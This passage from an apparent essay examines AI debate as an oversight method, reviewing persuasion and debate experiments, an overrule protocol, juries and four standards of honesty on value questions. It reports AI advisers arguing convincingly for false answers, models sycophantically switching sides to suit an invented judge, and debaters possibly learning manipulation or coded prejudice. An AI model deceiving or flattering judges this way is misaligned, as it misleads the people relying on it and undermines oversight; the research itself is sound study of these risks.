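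More importantly for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, the opponent never responded to the manipulated speech. The researchers reused the opponent's turns from the plain debate to isolate the effect of the manipulation. Those turns addressed the content of the argument but could not point out its padding or faulty reasoning. The experiment shows that an ordinary rebuttal does not cancel these techniques, but it doesn't test a rebuttal aimed at them.

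### Persuasion without an opponent

Other experiments use an adviser with no opponent, as in consultancy, and record how often people adopt the adviser's answer. They can show whether the true answer is easier to argue for when nobody argues against it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with more than 900 people. The two-choice questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and were counter-intuitive enough that people got about half wrong. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

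In the first experiment, the last conversation covered a question the participant was unsure about. The AI adviser always disagreed with the participant, so it argued for the truth when the participant was wrong and for a falsehood when the participant was right. It persuaded 76 per cent of participants when arguing for the truth and 82 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, but the difference was not significant.

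A truth advantage appeared when people started out more confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's earlier accuracy was unrelated to whether it now argued for the truth or a falsehood. The table shows their estimates of the percentage of people an AI adviser would persuade.

| Participant's first answer | 50 per cent confident | 90 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|
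| Wrong, adviser argues for the truth | 83 | 77 |
| Right, adviser argues for a falsehood | 82 | 60 |

The truth advantage was about 1 point among people who were 50 per cent confident and 17 points among those who were 90 per cent confident. It came almost entirely from people who were confident and right, because they resisted the false argument. Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, the judges' own knowledge countered the false argument, as an opponent does in a debate.

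On an unsettled question, few judges have that knowledge, and they do not find out afterwards whether they were right. When participants received the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to distrust an adviser who had been wrong. Without that feedback, an adviser who had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 per cent of them on the fifth question, compared with 90 per cent for one who had been right every time.

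In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person and others to GPT-5. The human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap was larger for the human advisers, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is unclear whether the truth advantage is smaller for AI advisers.

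Even when they argued for the true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One human adviser, for example, invented a reason why a helium balloon behaves as it does. Rewarding advisers when the true answer wins may therefore also reward false arguments for it.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI adviser with people who earned a bonus for persuading. In the main study, participants took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts. The AI adviser was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

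Participants chose the answer Claude recommended 88.6 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent. Truth's advantage may look large here partly because people who took the quiz alone already got most questions right. The percentage of correct answers shows the advisers' effect more clearly.

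| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

Claude roughly doubled the odds that participants would give the right answer when it argued for that answer, and roughly halved them when it argued for a wrong one. Human advisers changed the odds by a factor of about 1.5 in one direction and 1.4 in the other. By this measure, each kind of adviser had nearly the same influence whether the answer it argued for was true or false, and Claude, the more skilled adviser, had more influence in both directions.

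Over the ten questions, participants became less likely to follow Claude's wrong recommendations, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its correct ones kept their effect. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found a sharper drop among people who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. This learning again depended on people knowing enough to recognise when Claude was wrong.

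AI models have since become more persuasive than practised human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were on policy questions, including estimates for 43 elite debaters before and after coaching. None was higher than the AI's average. The comparison measured how far people changed their minds, so it shows that the models are persuasive but not whether they are more persuasive when arguing for the truth.

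These results are limited as evidence about debate because none of the studies included an opponent. They suggest that when people know little about a subject, a false case can be about as convincing as a true one if nobody answers it. Truth's advantage in a debate would have to come mainly from the opponent's replies. Jones and colleagues also found that AI advisers made outright false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer. This favours debate, because an opponent would nearly always have had something to refute.

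But those questions had known answers, mostly in science and mathematics. It is hard to defend a wrong answer about a falling object without saying something false about physics. Each economist in the minimum-wage example could defend the wrong side with four real cases. On questions like that, an opponent may have no false statement to attack.

### Can the opponent expose the technique?

Supporters of debate can reply that a debater will also be rewarded for exposing its opponent's tricks. If one side pads its speech with jargon, the other can restate it in plain words and show how little substance it has. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters were told to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic, and to point out flaws in each other's reasoning. People's accuracy still improved after those debates. Rhetoric on both sides therefore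 does not always overwhelm the evidence, although these debaters were not trained to win.

The detective-story experiment gives some idea of how much exposing manipulation might help. Only 30 per cent of the judges in manipulated debates could identify the manipulated side afterwards. Those who could had voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have weakened its effect, or these judges may have noticed it because they already disbelieved that side and looked at it more critically.

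However, the judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52 per cent of the time, and the others 51 per cent. The manipulation appeared equally often on both sides, so a judge who discounts a manipulated speech will sometimes discount the truth. Judges who recognise a technique still need a reason to believe the right answer.

A debater can also accuse an honest opponent of trickery. Of the judges who read a plain debate, 49 per cent reported noticing biased debating behaviour, compared with 55 per cent of those who read a manipulated one. If judges can barely tell the difference, a false accusation can win the debate for either side.

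In the necklace story, the judge could set the accusation aside and look at the marks on the carpet. The city council deciding whether to close its main street has no such evidence. Suppose one debater describes an elderly resident kept awake by traffic. The opponent calls this an emotional appeal, and the first debater replies that the council should consider the resident's lost sleep. Both have a point. To decide whether the story is manipulation or evidence, the council has to know how much the lost sleep should count, which was the original question.

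Splitting the question into smaller ones may not avoid this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when a task requires judgement, some of its parts do too. Its example is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, and one misjudged experiment could invalidate a conclusion that depends on it. Splitting still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far this holds for such tasks.

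Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist so that they consider the evidence, logic and replies before deciding. They note that similar procedures have made decisions more consistent across court judges. Greater consistency reduces random error, but the judges may still share a bias. Debaters could also learn to write speeches that satisfy the checklist.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

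Irving's 2025 post proposes changing the rules instead of relying on the judge to notice the manipulation. It assumes that people are wrong on only a small share of questions, called ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. If ε is 1 per cent, Bob may choose up to 1 per cent of questions on which to overrule the human judges. If the debate depends on one of these questions, he decides the answer himself.

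Bob doesn't have to prove that people are wrong about the questions he chooses. If Alice's case relies on a mistake people regularly make, he can stop her from using it. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would still hold if people were wrong about any 1 per cent of questions.

A list of every question Bob would overrule would be far too long to write out, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of him, called Cliff, as in cross-examination. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human judges, Cliff says whether to overrule them, and the system then resets him so that he cannot adapt to the debate. Testers also ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he does not overrule too many. A drawback is that Cliff must have worked out his strategy in advance.

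The post identifies a more serious problem, which is that the 1 per cent depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters could steer half of their debates towards those questions, and judges would then be wrong in half of the debates. Developers could instead apply the limit to the questions on which trained debaters actually end up. They can observe these questions, but they would still have to assume that people are wrong on only 1 per cent of them.

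A commenter asks how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. One suggestion in reply is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judges. This works only if the experts do not share the judges' bias. The other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. That would base ε on what keeps the system useful rather than on the true error rate.

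The same commenter worries that Bob could use his power against true answers. Their example is a debate about whether a particular program will ever stop running. Questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. The same could happen to the council. Questions about noise, deliveries and shops on one street make up far less than 1 per cent of the questions people face. If Bob may overrule them all, Alice cannot establish that closing the street is right, even if it is. The protocol would block her good arguments along with her manipulations, much as distrusting every long argument would block sound arguments along with obfuscated ones.

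The proposal also addresses only errors in people's answers to the final questions. Irving says in a forum comment that systematic human bias can cause problems even before debate is involved. If people would reach the wrong conclusion after examining the whole tree of arguments, a debate that perfectly reproduces this examination will reach the same wrong conclusion.

### The case for juries

A jury might reduce the effect of its members' weaknesses, because in theory jurors who make different mistakes will outvote each other's errors. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and argue that cognitive and social science can help make human judgements more reliable. Juries are a long-standing social tool for this.

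The formula for correlated evidence also applies to jurors, so nine jurors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent ones. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found this limit in practice. The strongest models shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single model.

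A persuasive technique can mislead a jury even if its members err independently, as long as it makes each of them more likely to err in the same direction. In the manipulated detective debates, 58.6 per cent of judges chose the manipulated side. If nine jurors each independently had that probability of choosing it, a majority would do so about 70 per cent of the time. The truth advantage would also grow, but only from 51.5 to about 54 per cent. Majority voting strengthens whichever influence is already stronger, so adding similar jurors would make the manipulation more effective.

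A diverse jury helps the truth if each persuasive technique works on only some people. Suppose a jury has equal numbers of three kinds of juror, each susceptible to a different technique, and good evidence persuades all of them. A debater with room for only one technique wins a third of the votes and loses, but one with room for two wins two-thirds. A tight word limit would then help the truth, provided the evidence also fits.

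We do not know whether people differ in this way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found the average shift among participants aged 18 to 73 living in 35 countries, but they did not compare countries or age groups, so the average may hide differences. However, judges who said they were familiar with a particular manipulation followed it just as often as everyone else, which suggests that adding people who know about rhetoric would not be enough.

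On the main street question, we can't even assume that good evidence will persuade everyone. The same fact about deliveries may sway a shopkeeper and hardly matter to a resident. If the jury splits five to four, a debating technique may have misled some jurors, or the jurors may simply care about different things. Voudouris and colleagues list biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks, but a vote count can't distinguish between them.

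The detective-story experiment suggests a way to separate them. It measures manipulation by comparing verdicts on versions of a debate that contain the same facts, so nobody has to know the right answer. Researchers could show similar juries a plain version of the main street debate and versions in which one side or the other uses a known technique. If the verdicts differ, the technique has influenced them. This test would miss techniques that nobody thought to include, and AI debaters may learn some of those in training.

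## What honesty can mean on a question of value

Researchers can look for manipulation without knowing the right answer, but truth can give a debater an advantage only if the question has a true answer. When a question depends on what matters and how much, people disagree about whether it has a true answer and what would make an answer true.

Kovařík and Carey name one such question, which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. They contrast it with solving equations or playing Go, where it is easy to tell who won. On immigration, they warn, misleading arguments may allow "a compelling lie" to defeat the correct answer. Their model takes the measure of an answer's distance from the truth as given. For a question of value, there are at least four candidates for what the measure should be:

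1. **A moral fact** that holds whatever anybody thinks.
2. **The judge's informed verdict**, which is the one she would reach with full information and careful reflection.
3. **The judge's present values**, correctly applied to the facts.
4. **The debater's sincere belief.**

### Two immigration policies

Suppose a country is choosing between two immigration policies that would admit the same number of people. The skills policy selects workers with qualifications that employers need, and the family policy selects relatives of people who already live there. The table shows the benefits of each policy in invented units.

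| Benefit | Skills policy | Family policy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' income | 6 | 2 |
| Residents' family life | 0 | 3 |
| Migrants' income | 5 | 4 |
| Migrants' family life | 0 | 4 |

The numbers are the factual premises. To say which policy is better for society, somebody also has to define benefit, for example by deciding whether it includes family life as well as income. They also have to weight the interests, by deciding how much a benefit to a migrant counts compared with the same benefit to a resident. Measuring income and family life in the same units, as the table does, is already a value judgement.

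If only income counts, the skills policy is better whether migrants count fully or not at all. If family life counts too, and a migrant's interests count w times as much as a resident's, the totals are:

skills policy = 6 + 5w

family policy = 5 + 8w

The family policy is then better if w is more than one third, so two people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the policy.

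Now suppose that the judge counts family life and currently sets w at 0.2, but would raise it to 0.5 after careful reflection. Suppose also that there is a moral fact that w should be 1, and that one debater gives migrants equal weight but believes that only income matters. The four standards then give these results:

| Standard | Skills policy | Family policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral fact | 11 | 13 | Family |
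| Judge's informed verdict | 8.5 | 9 | Family |
| Judge's present values | 7 | 6.6 | Skills |
| Debater's sincere belief | 11 | 6 | Skills |

In practice, nobody could fill in the first two rows with confidence. But to measure a truth advantage on a question like this, an experimenter has to choose one of the rows as the reference answer.

### A moral fact independent of anyone's view

If the family policy is better as a matter of moral fact, it has to win an incentive-compatible debate, even when the judge starts with w at 0.2. Its defender would have to persuade her to raise w above one third, and the opponent would have to be unable to talk her out of it. This requires a judge who is easier to move towards the moral truth than away from it.

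The main objection is that argument cannot establish such a fact. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that people can argue about morals only if they already share some system of values. Two people with different ultimate values could agree on all the evidence and still disagree, without either making a mistake in reasoning. A related objection is that moral facts would be very strange, and it is hard to see how anyone could detect them. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, counts the argument from strangeness among the most important arguments for separating values from facts.

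Peter Railton replied to both objections in *Moral Realism* (1986). He argues that science also depends on values, because evidence alone cannot force anybody to accept a theory. People also need standards for choosing between theories, and what it is rational for them to believe depends partly on their goals. He answers the objection that moral facts would be strange by arguing that they could consist of natural facts, which people can learn about from experience. *Realism Moral* (2014) lists several natural properties that philosophers have identified with value, including being pleasant, being what people would prefer with full information, and being what an impartial spectator would approve of.

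Railton's reply makes it more plausible that moral facts exist, but debate also needs a judge who can respond to them. A country might learn from decades of experience that it chose the wrong policy, but a judge has to decide when the debate ends. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to rely on human judgement. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell take no position on whether anything is objectively good, but say that developers cannot yet use objective goodness as a training target. If developers train debaters on judges' verdicts instead, the debaters will learn to give the morally correct answer only to the extent that judges can already recognise it.

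### The verdict after full information and reflection

Irving and Askell point out that people answer questions about their values badly when they are biased, lack knowledge or cannot think for long enough. They prefer to define the right answer as the one a person would give without these limits.

Railton's account of what is good for someone is similar. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on this account clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk. The account covers what is good for one person, but the immigration question also requires combining the interests of many people.

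John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium applies more directly to such questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with judgements they made when they were well informed, calm and had no stake in the result. They then look for general principles that fit these judgements, consider the arguments for and against them, and revise the judgements and principles until they agree. The immigration judge might believe that a country owes more to its residents, but also that it would be wrong to pay a migrant nurse less than her colleagues. While looking for a principle that fits both beliefs, she may change how much weight she gives to migrants.

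Debate is incentive-compatible by this standard only if the answer that wins a short debate is the one the judge would reach after full reflection. Suppose the debaters know she would eventually set w at 0.5, but that the best arguments would raise it only to 0.3 in the time available. The skills policy would still win by 7.5 to 7.4, so both debaters would do best to defend it.

Critics object that reflection may have no single end point. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on where they started and how their reflection went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of moral questions influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders reply that people who know about these effects can try to correct for them. If two conclusions remain after that, both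 may be justified. Railton similarly allows that several different things might be equally good for the same person.

A philosopher may be able to accept that two conclusions are both justified, but debaters could exploit this. Suppose the judge would settle on 0.5 if she thought about separated families first, and on 0.2 if she thought about low-paid residents first. Each debater would try to get her to think first about the group that favors its answer. Neither would be leading her away from her informed verdict, because she has two, so the truth advantage would be undefined.

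The philosopher Richard Brandt raised another objection, arguing that confidence in a moral belief does not make it credible. Reflection might therefore only make a person's prejudices consistent with each other. Defenders reply that a belief gains credibility by surviving all the relevant arguments. If so, a debate could add credibility by supplying arguments the judge would not have thought of, but a short debate can supply only a few.

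### The judge's present values

The judge's present values are the easiest standard to use. With w at 0.2, the skills policy scores higher, 7 to 6.6, and a debater who claims otherwise is wrong about the facts or the arithmetic. An incentive-compatible debate would have to let the opponent expose that mistake. This resembles the choice between two builders under a published scoring scheme, except that the scheme is in the judge's head.

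The debaters therefore have to know her values. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters may have only imperfect information when a question involves human preferences. The judge may not know her own values precisely either, since few people have put a number on how much a migrant's interests count. A debater who tells her what her values imply may also influence those values.

A more serious objection is that her present values may be mistaken. Railton notes that people's wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, as Lonnie's craving for milk did. Irving and Askell warn that if a judge has an ethical bias and likes hearing it reinforced, the debates she judges could become even more biased.

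One reply is that correcting people's factual beliefs often corrects their values too. Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he knew what milk would do to him, and Railton observes that people with very different desires tend to have very different beliefs. Correcting beliefs helps when the judge gives migrants little weight because she is misinformed about them. If she knows all the facts and still gives them little weight, this standard provides no basis for calling her wrong. Some people may see that as an advantage, since the alternative is a system that overrides people's values because it predicts they would change their minds.

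### The debater's sincere belief

In everyday life, being honest means saying what you believe. By this standard, the debater who thinks only income matters is honest when it argues for the skills policy, even if it is wrong. Carro and colleagues understand lying the same way.

A debate is incentive-compatible in this sense if debaters do best by saying what they believe. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a debater that believes in the family policy will usually do better by defending the skills policy if the judge's values favour it.

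A debater can meet this standard of sincerity and still be wrong, and two copies of the same model may share a mistake. Sincerity is also hard to reward. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the debaters could cooperate on lies that sound consistent.

A defender of this standard could say that sincerity still has value because it at least tells the judge what the system would recommend. Irving and colleagues also think that if each debater could see the other's internal computations, intentional lies would be trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. For the immigration question, this works only if the model has a settled belief about how much migrants' interests should count, and a model trained on judges' verdicts may have only a prediction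 of what judges think.

### What a debater can refute and what it can only contest

A debater refutes a claim by showing that it conflicts with something the judge accepts or can check, and contests a claim by giving reasons against it that the judge may reasonably reject. The immigration debate contains both claims that can be refuted and claims that can only be contested.

| Claim | Part of the question | What the opponent can do |
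|---|---|---|
| "The skills policy adds 6 to residents' income." | Factual premise | Refute it if it is false and the judge can check the evidence |
| "With your values, the family policy is better." | Applying the values | Refute it by redoing the sum |
| "Benefit means income." | Definition of benefit | Refute it if the questioner has defined benefit differently, and otherwise only contest it |
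| "A migrant's interests count a fifth as much as a resident's." | Weighting of interests | Contest it, or show that it conflicts with another of the judge's beliefs |

Even the factual premises may be hard to settle. For example, an estimate of how immigration affects incomes can rest on a long argument, and many judges will already have strong beliefs about the effect.

The judge can respond to an inconsistency in more than one way. Suppose she gives migrants' income full weight and counts residents' family life, but ignores migrants' family life. The skills policy then leads by 11 to 9. A debater defending the family policy points out that she treats the same benefit differently for different people. If she counts migrants' family life too, the family policy wins by 13 to 11. But she could also remove the inconsistency by ignoring family life for everybody, or by ignoring migrants altogether,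 and the skills policy would win either way. The debater has shown that she can't consistently hold all her beliefs, but it can only argue about which one she should give up.

A debater could avoid some of these problems with a conditional answer, such as "If family life counts, the family policy is better when a migrant's interests count for more than a third of a resident's." People with different values can all accept this statement, and it is false if the numbers behind it are wrong. If the skills policy added 8 to residents' income instead of 6, the family policy would not be better unless migrants counted for more than residents. An opponent could therefore refute the conditional answer like any other factual claim. The country would still have to decide how much migrants' interests count, but it would know how that decision affected the choice of policy. Debate can produce such answers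 only if debaters are free to write their own and judges prefer them to a confident "the family policy".

### Judges who differ in values

In the holiday example, the judge was also the traveller, so her preferences could settle the question. But an immigration policy affects millions of people who want different things. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about what is good even after full reflection.

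Suppose that 60 per cent of judges set w at 0.2 and the other 40 per cent set it at 0.8. They all give family life some weight, know the facts and apply their values without error. A debater who knows the judge's values will argue for the skills policy before the first group and the family policy before the second. A debater who does not know them will always argue for the skills policy, because it wins 60 per cent of the time. If the developers recruited judges in a region where the percentages were reversed, this debater would learn to argue for the family policy instead, even though the policies were the same.

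Debaters in the COVID-19 debates had a similar incentive to agree with the judge, but there it could lead to factually wrong verdicts. Here, each verdict is right by the judge's present values, but a system trained this way would still mislead people if it presented the majority's preference as the answer to which policy is better.

With a panel, a debater gains less from knowing one judge's values but still has a reason to appeal to the majority. If developers drew nine judges at random from the original pool, a majority would choose the skills policy about 73 per cent of the time. The earlier calculations about panels rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention, but the theorem assumes that the judges are all looking for the same right answer. If they differ only in their values, a larger panel just shows more reliably which values are more common. Reporting the share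 of votes would at least show that the panel was divided.

Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to better judges, whom developers might identify by how often they agree with the majority or by tests of open-mindedness. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", like the amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals. Researchers could identify superforecasters by checking their predictions against events, but no event will show how much a migrant's interests should count. If developers selected judges who agreed with the majority, they would exclude people with minority values as well as people who reason badly. Irving and Askell acknowledge that any method of selecting judges needs careful checking for bias. Developers could reduce the problem by testing judges only on facts and logic, then choosing a panel whose values reflect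 those of the population.

They could also give every judge the same principles. If the principles count family life and give migrants half weight, the family policy wins 9 to 8.5 whoever the judge is. Debaters then gain nothing from knowing a judge's own values, provided she follows the principles. But people will find it hard to agree on principles this precise, and a vague one, such as "give fair weight to newcomers", lets each judge interpret it by her own values. Rawls's later work offers some hope of agreement, because he argued that people with different moral and religious views could support the same political principles for different reasons. Debaters could then argue about how to apply those principles, but whoever wrote them would already have made the main value judgements.

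Irving and Askell do not think an AI system has to answer every question. When an answer depends on a disagreement between people, they suggest that the system either choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the matter for people to deliberate further. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, but not in every case, such as when a driver's brakes have failed. On immigration, inaction keeps the present policy in place, which may suit one side better than the other. An AI adviser could still decline to choose between the policies and explain where people disagree.

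### Does debate help with questions of value?

The best argument that truth has the advantage on questions of value is that people's answers to them depend heavily on facts and reasoning. A judge who overestimates what migrants cost may oppose a policy that her own values favour. In a debate, the side defending that policy has a reason to correct her if the correction would win the debate, while a lone adviser arguing against the policy would leave the mistake alone. Irving and Askell expect people to answer more accurately when asked which option they prefer given an argument than when asked for their preference directly. They also point out that judges do not need a consistent moral theory for this.

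Debate might also expose prejudices that people would not defend openly. Irving and Askell describe a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them names that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest having people debate whether to call the applicant back. A debater who argued against a candidate because of the name might look obviously racist, which could move at least some judges away from discrimination. Researchers could measure this effect without knowing whom the employer should hire, because most people agree that the name should not matter. Irving and colleagues similarly propose testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people tend to be biased. They regard it as an open question whether debate can persuade people to give up moral feelings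 that are wrong.

The best argument against debate is that each verdict combines the judge's view of the facts with her values, and a debater who wins gets the same reward whichever of the two he changed. He gains from correcting a mistake only if the correction might change the verdict. If a judge gives migrants no weight, neither debater has a reason to correct her beliefs about their wages. If the weight she gives them is just below one third, a moving story about a separated family may do more for the family policy than any statistic. That story may be true, like the one about the sleepless resident on the main street, and in that case it doesn't matter whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

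Debaters may also learn to appeal to prejudice indirectly. Irving and Askell give the example of a system that learns to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way. An opponent can explain the code, but this will not help if the judge agrees with the message. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that makes strong judges' decisions better and weak judges' decisions worse. The threshold of judging ability that Irving and colleagues suggested would separate strong judges from weak ones, but Irving and Askell call it only an intuition and say that it may differ widely between questions. On a question of value, the threshold also depends on which of the four standards defines a good decision.

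The argument for debate is more convincing for factual premises and for applying agreed values, which make up much of any policy dispute. A truth advantage means the same thing there as on other questions. For the weights given to competing values, the argument depends on whether judges decide after a short debate as they would after long reflection. Researchers could test this by asking the same judges again after several weeks of reading and discussion. If the verdicts stayed the same, that would not prove them right, and Railton warns that giving people more information may change the preferences researchers want to measure. But if many judges changed their minds, developers would know that they were rewarding debaters for verdicts the judges would later reject.

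## Experiments on moral and opinion questions

Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral and opinion questions, counting a debater as honest when it argued for what it believed. They concluded that AI models argue better for positions they hold. They take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Measuring beliefs and inventing a judge

Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas from two existing sets, and 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times. Carro and colleagues treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those where any model's answer changed, leaving 145.

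They acknowledge that this is a weak way to measure belief. The selection probably also favoured easy questions, because models are more likely to change their answers on hard ones. The remaining questions included whether a judge should take a bribe, whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications, and whether to joke about the height of a shopper who can't reach a shelf.

Before each sequential debate, one model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's belief. For example, when a model put duty above retribution, they described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. They gave the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, no such persona and instructed it to be objective.

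Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. In sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying. In simultaneous debates, both debaters wrote at the same time, each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate with the speeches in both orders. Carro and colleagues also ran consultancies. They did not train any of the models to win.

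The models often gave up their own belief and chose the side the invented judge would prefer, but they rarely did so without a description of the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference, in both debate and consultancy). Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, although they had told the models that the goal was to convince the judge. The COVID-19 figures implied that a debater trying to win should agree with the judge, and these models often sided with the invented judge without any training on verdicts. The experiment can't show whether switching sides helped them win, because the real judge did not have the invented judge's views.

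### Arguing for a belief and against it

In the simultaneous debates, o3 was the strongest debater and won between 61 and 80 per cent of its debates against each of the other models. To measure the effect of belief, Carro and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings (the measure of playing strength used in chess), one for debates in which it defended its belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models had a higher rating when they defended their belief, and they also won more often in consultancy when they did so.

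In another test, however, GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, and rated those against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

Even if models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, this only weakly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Models had the same advantage in consultancy, where no opponent refutes them, so an opponent's replies cannot fully explain it. The models had also been through RLHF that encouraged honesty, so they may have lacked the practice at lying that debate training would give them, a problem Irving and Askell warned about.

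### When the judge shares the debater's belief

The debater's belief may have had no effect on its persuasiveness. If the judge held the same belief, it would tend to side with whichever debater defended it. The table shows how often the judge chose its more frequent pick on each question, along with the average that coin tosses would produce.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Verdicts for the more frequent side (%) | Expected from coin tosses (%) |
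|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7 | 64 |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9 | 61 |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5 | 58 |

The judge usually chose the same side whichever model defended it. Carro and colleagues themselves infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that models argue equally well for and against their beliefs, that the judge picks the side it prefers 85 per cent of the time, and that debater and judge agree on 80 per cent of questions. A debater defending its belief would then win

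0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71 per cent

of the time, and one arguing against its belief would win 29 per cent. That is a gap of about 155 Elo points, slightly more than the 146 points between o3 and GPT-4o in the simultaneous debates. It would look as if belief made models much more persuasive, although it had no effect on their arguments.

Agreement on 80 per cent of questions is plausible because some of them, such as whether to take a bribe, have obvious answers. The quality ratings also fit this explanation, because a side that the judge already favours can win with worse arguments. But the ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from GPT-5-chat, which did not judge the debates and compared single arguments out of context.

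The design does not rule out this explanation. Every model argues both sides, which makes the comparison between models fair. But a model that switches from the side it believes to the opposite side may also be switching from the side the judge prefers to the side the judge rejects. Carro and colleagues leave measuring judges' beliefs to future work.

If one side of a question has better arguments, models may tend to believe that side and even an unbiased judge may tend to choose it. The invented judge could also have affected the results, because the debaters' instructions for writing their speeches described it again. A debater defending revenge, for example, might have appealed to a vindictiveness that the real judge did not have.

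### A comparison that keeps the side fixed

A better test would compare two debaters defending the same side, one that believes it and one that doesn't. For example, if o3 believes "yes" on some questions and GPT-4o believes "no", each would argue for "yes" against the same third model and before the same judge. The judge's preference and the strength of the case for "yes" would then be the same for both.

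o3 may win more often just because it debates better, so the test also needs questions on which only GPT-4o believes the answer is "yes". The results in the table are invented.

| Who believes "yes" | o3 wins arguing "yes" (%) | GPT-4o wins arguing "yes" (%) | o3's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only o3 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Only GPT-4o | 62 | 58 | 4 |

If belief helps both models equally, it increases o3's lead in the first row and reduces it by the same amount in the second. Belief therefore adds 8 points, half the difference between the two leads, and o3's greater skill adds 12. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could try this comparison on the existing debates if the models disagreed on enough of the 145 questions.

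A simpler check would be to ask the judge for its own answers beforehand, then look at the debates in which it disagreed with the debater. This would not show whether one side had better arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a later study by several of the same researchers, recorded judges' beliefs in advance, but for factual claims.

### Sincere but mistaken debaters

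Because a sincere debater can be mistaken, even a reliable advantage for sincerity would not necessarily be a truth advantage. Suppose a model's beliefs are right on 70 per cent of questions, by one of the standards other than sincerity, and the side it believes wins 60 per cent of debates. The right side would then win

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent

of the time. A judge who simply asked the model what it believed, and got a sincere reply, would be right 70 per cent of the time. An advantage for sincerity would be most useful when developers cannot rely on the model to reply sincerely.

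### The advantage of speaking second

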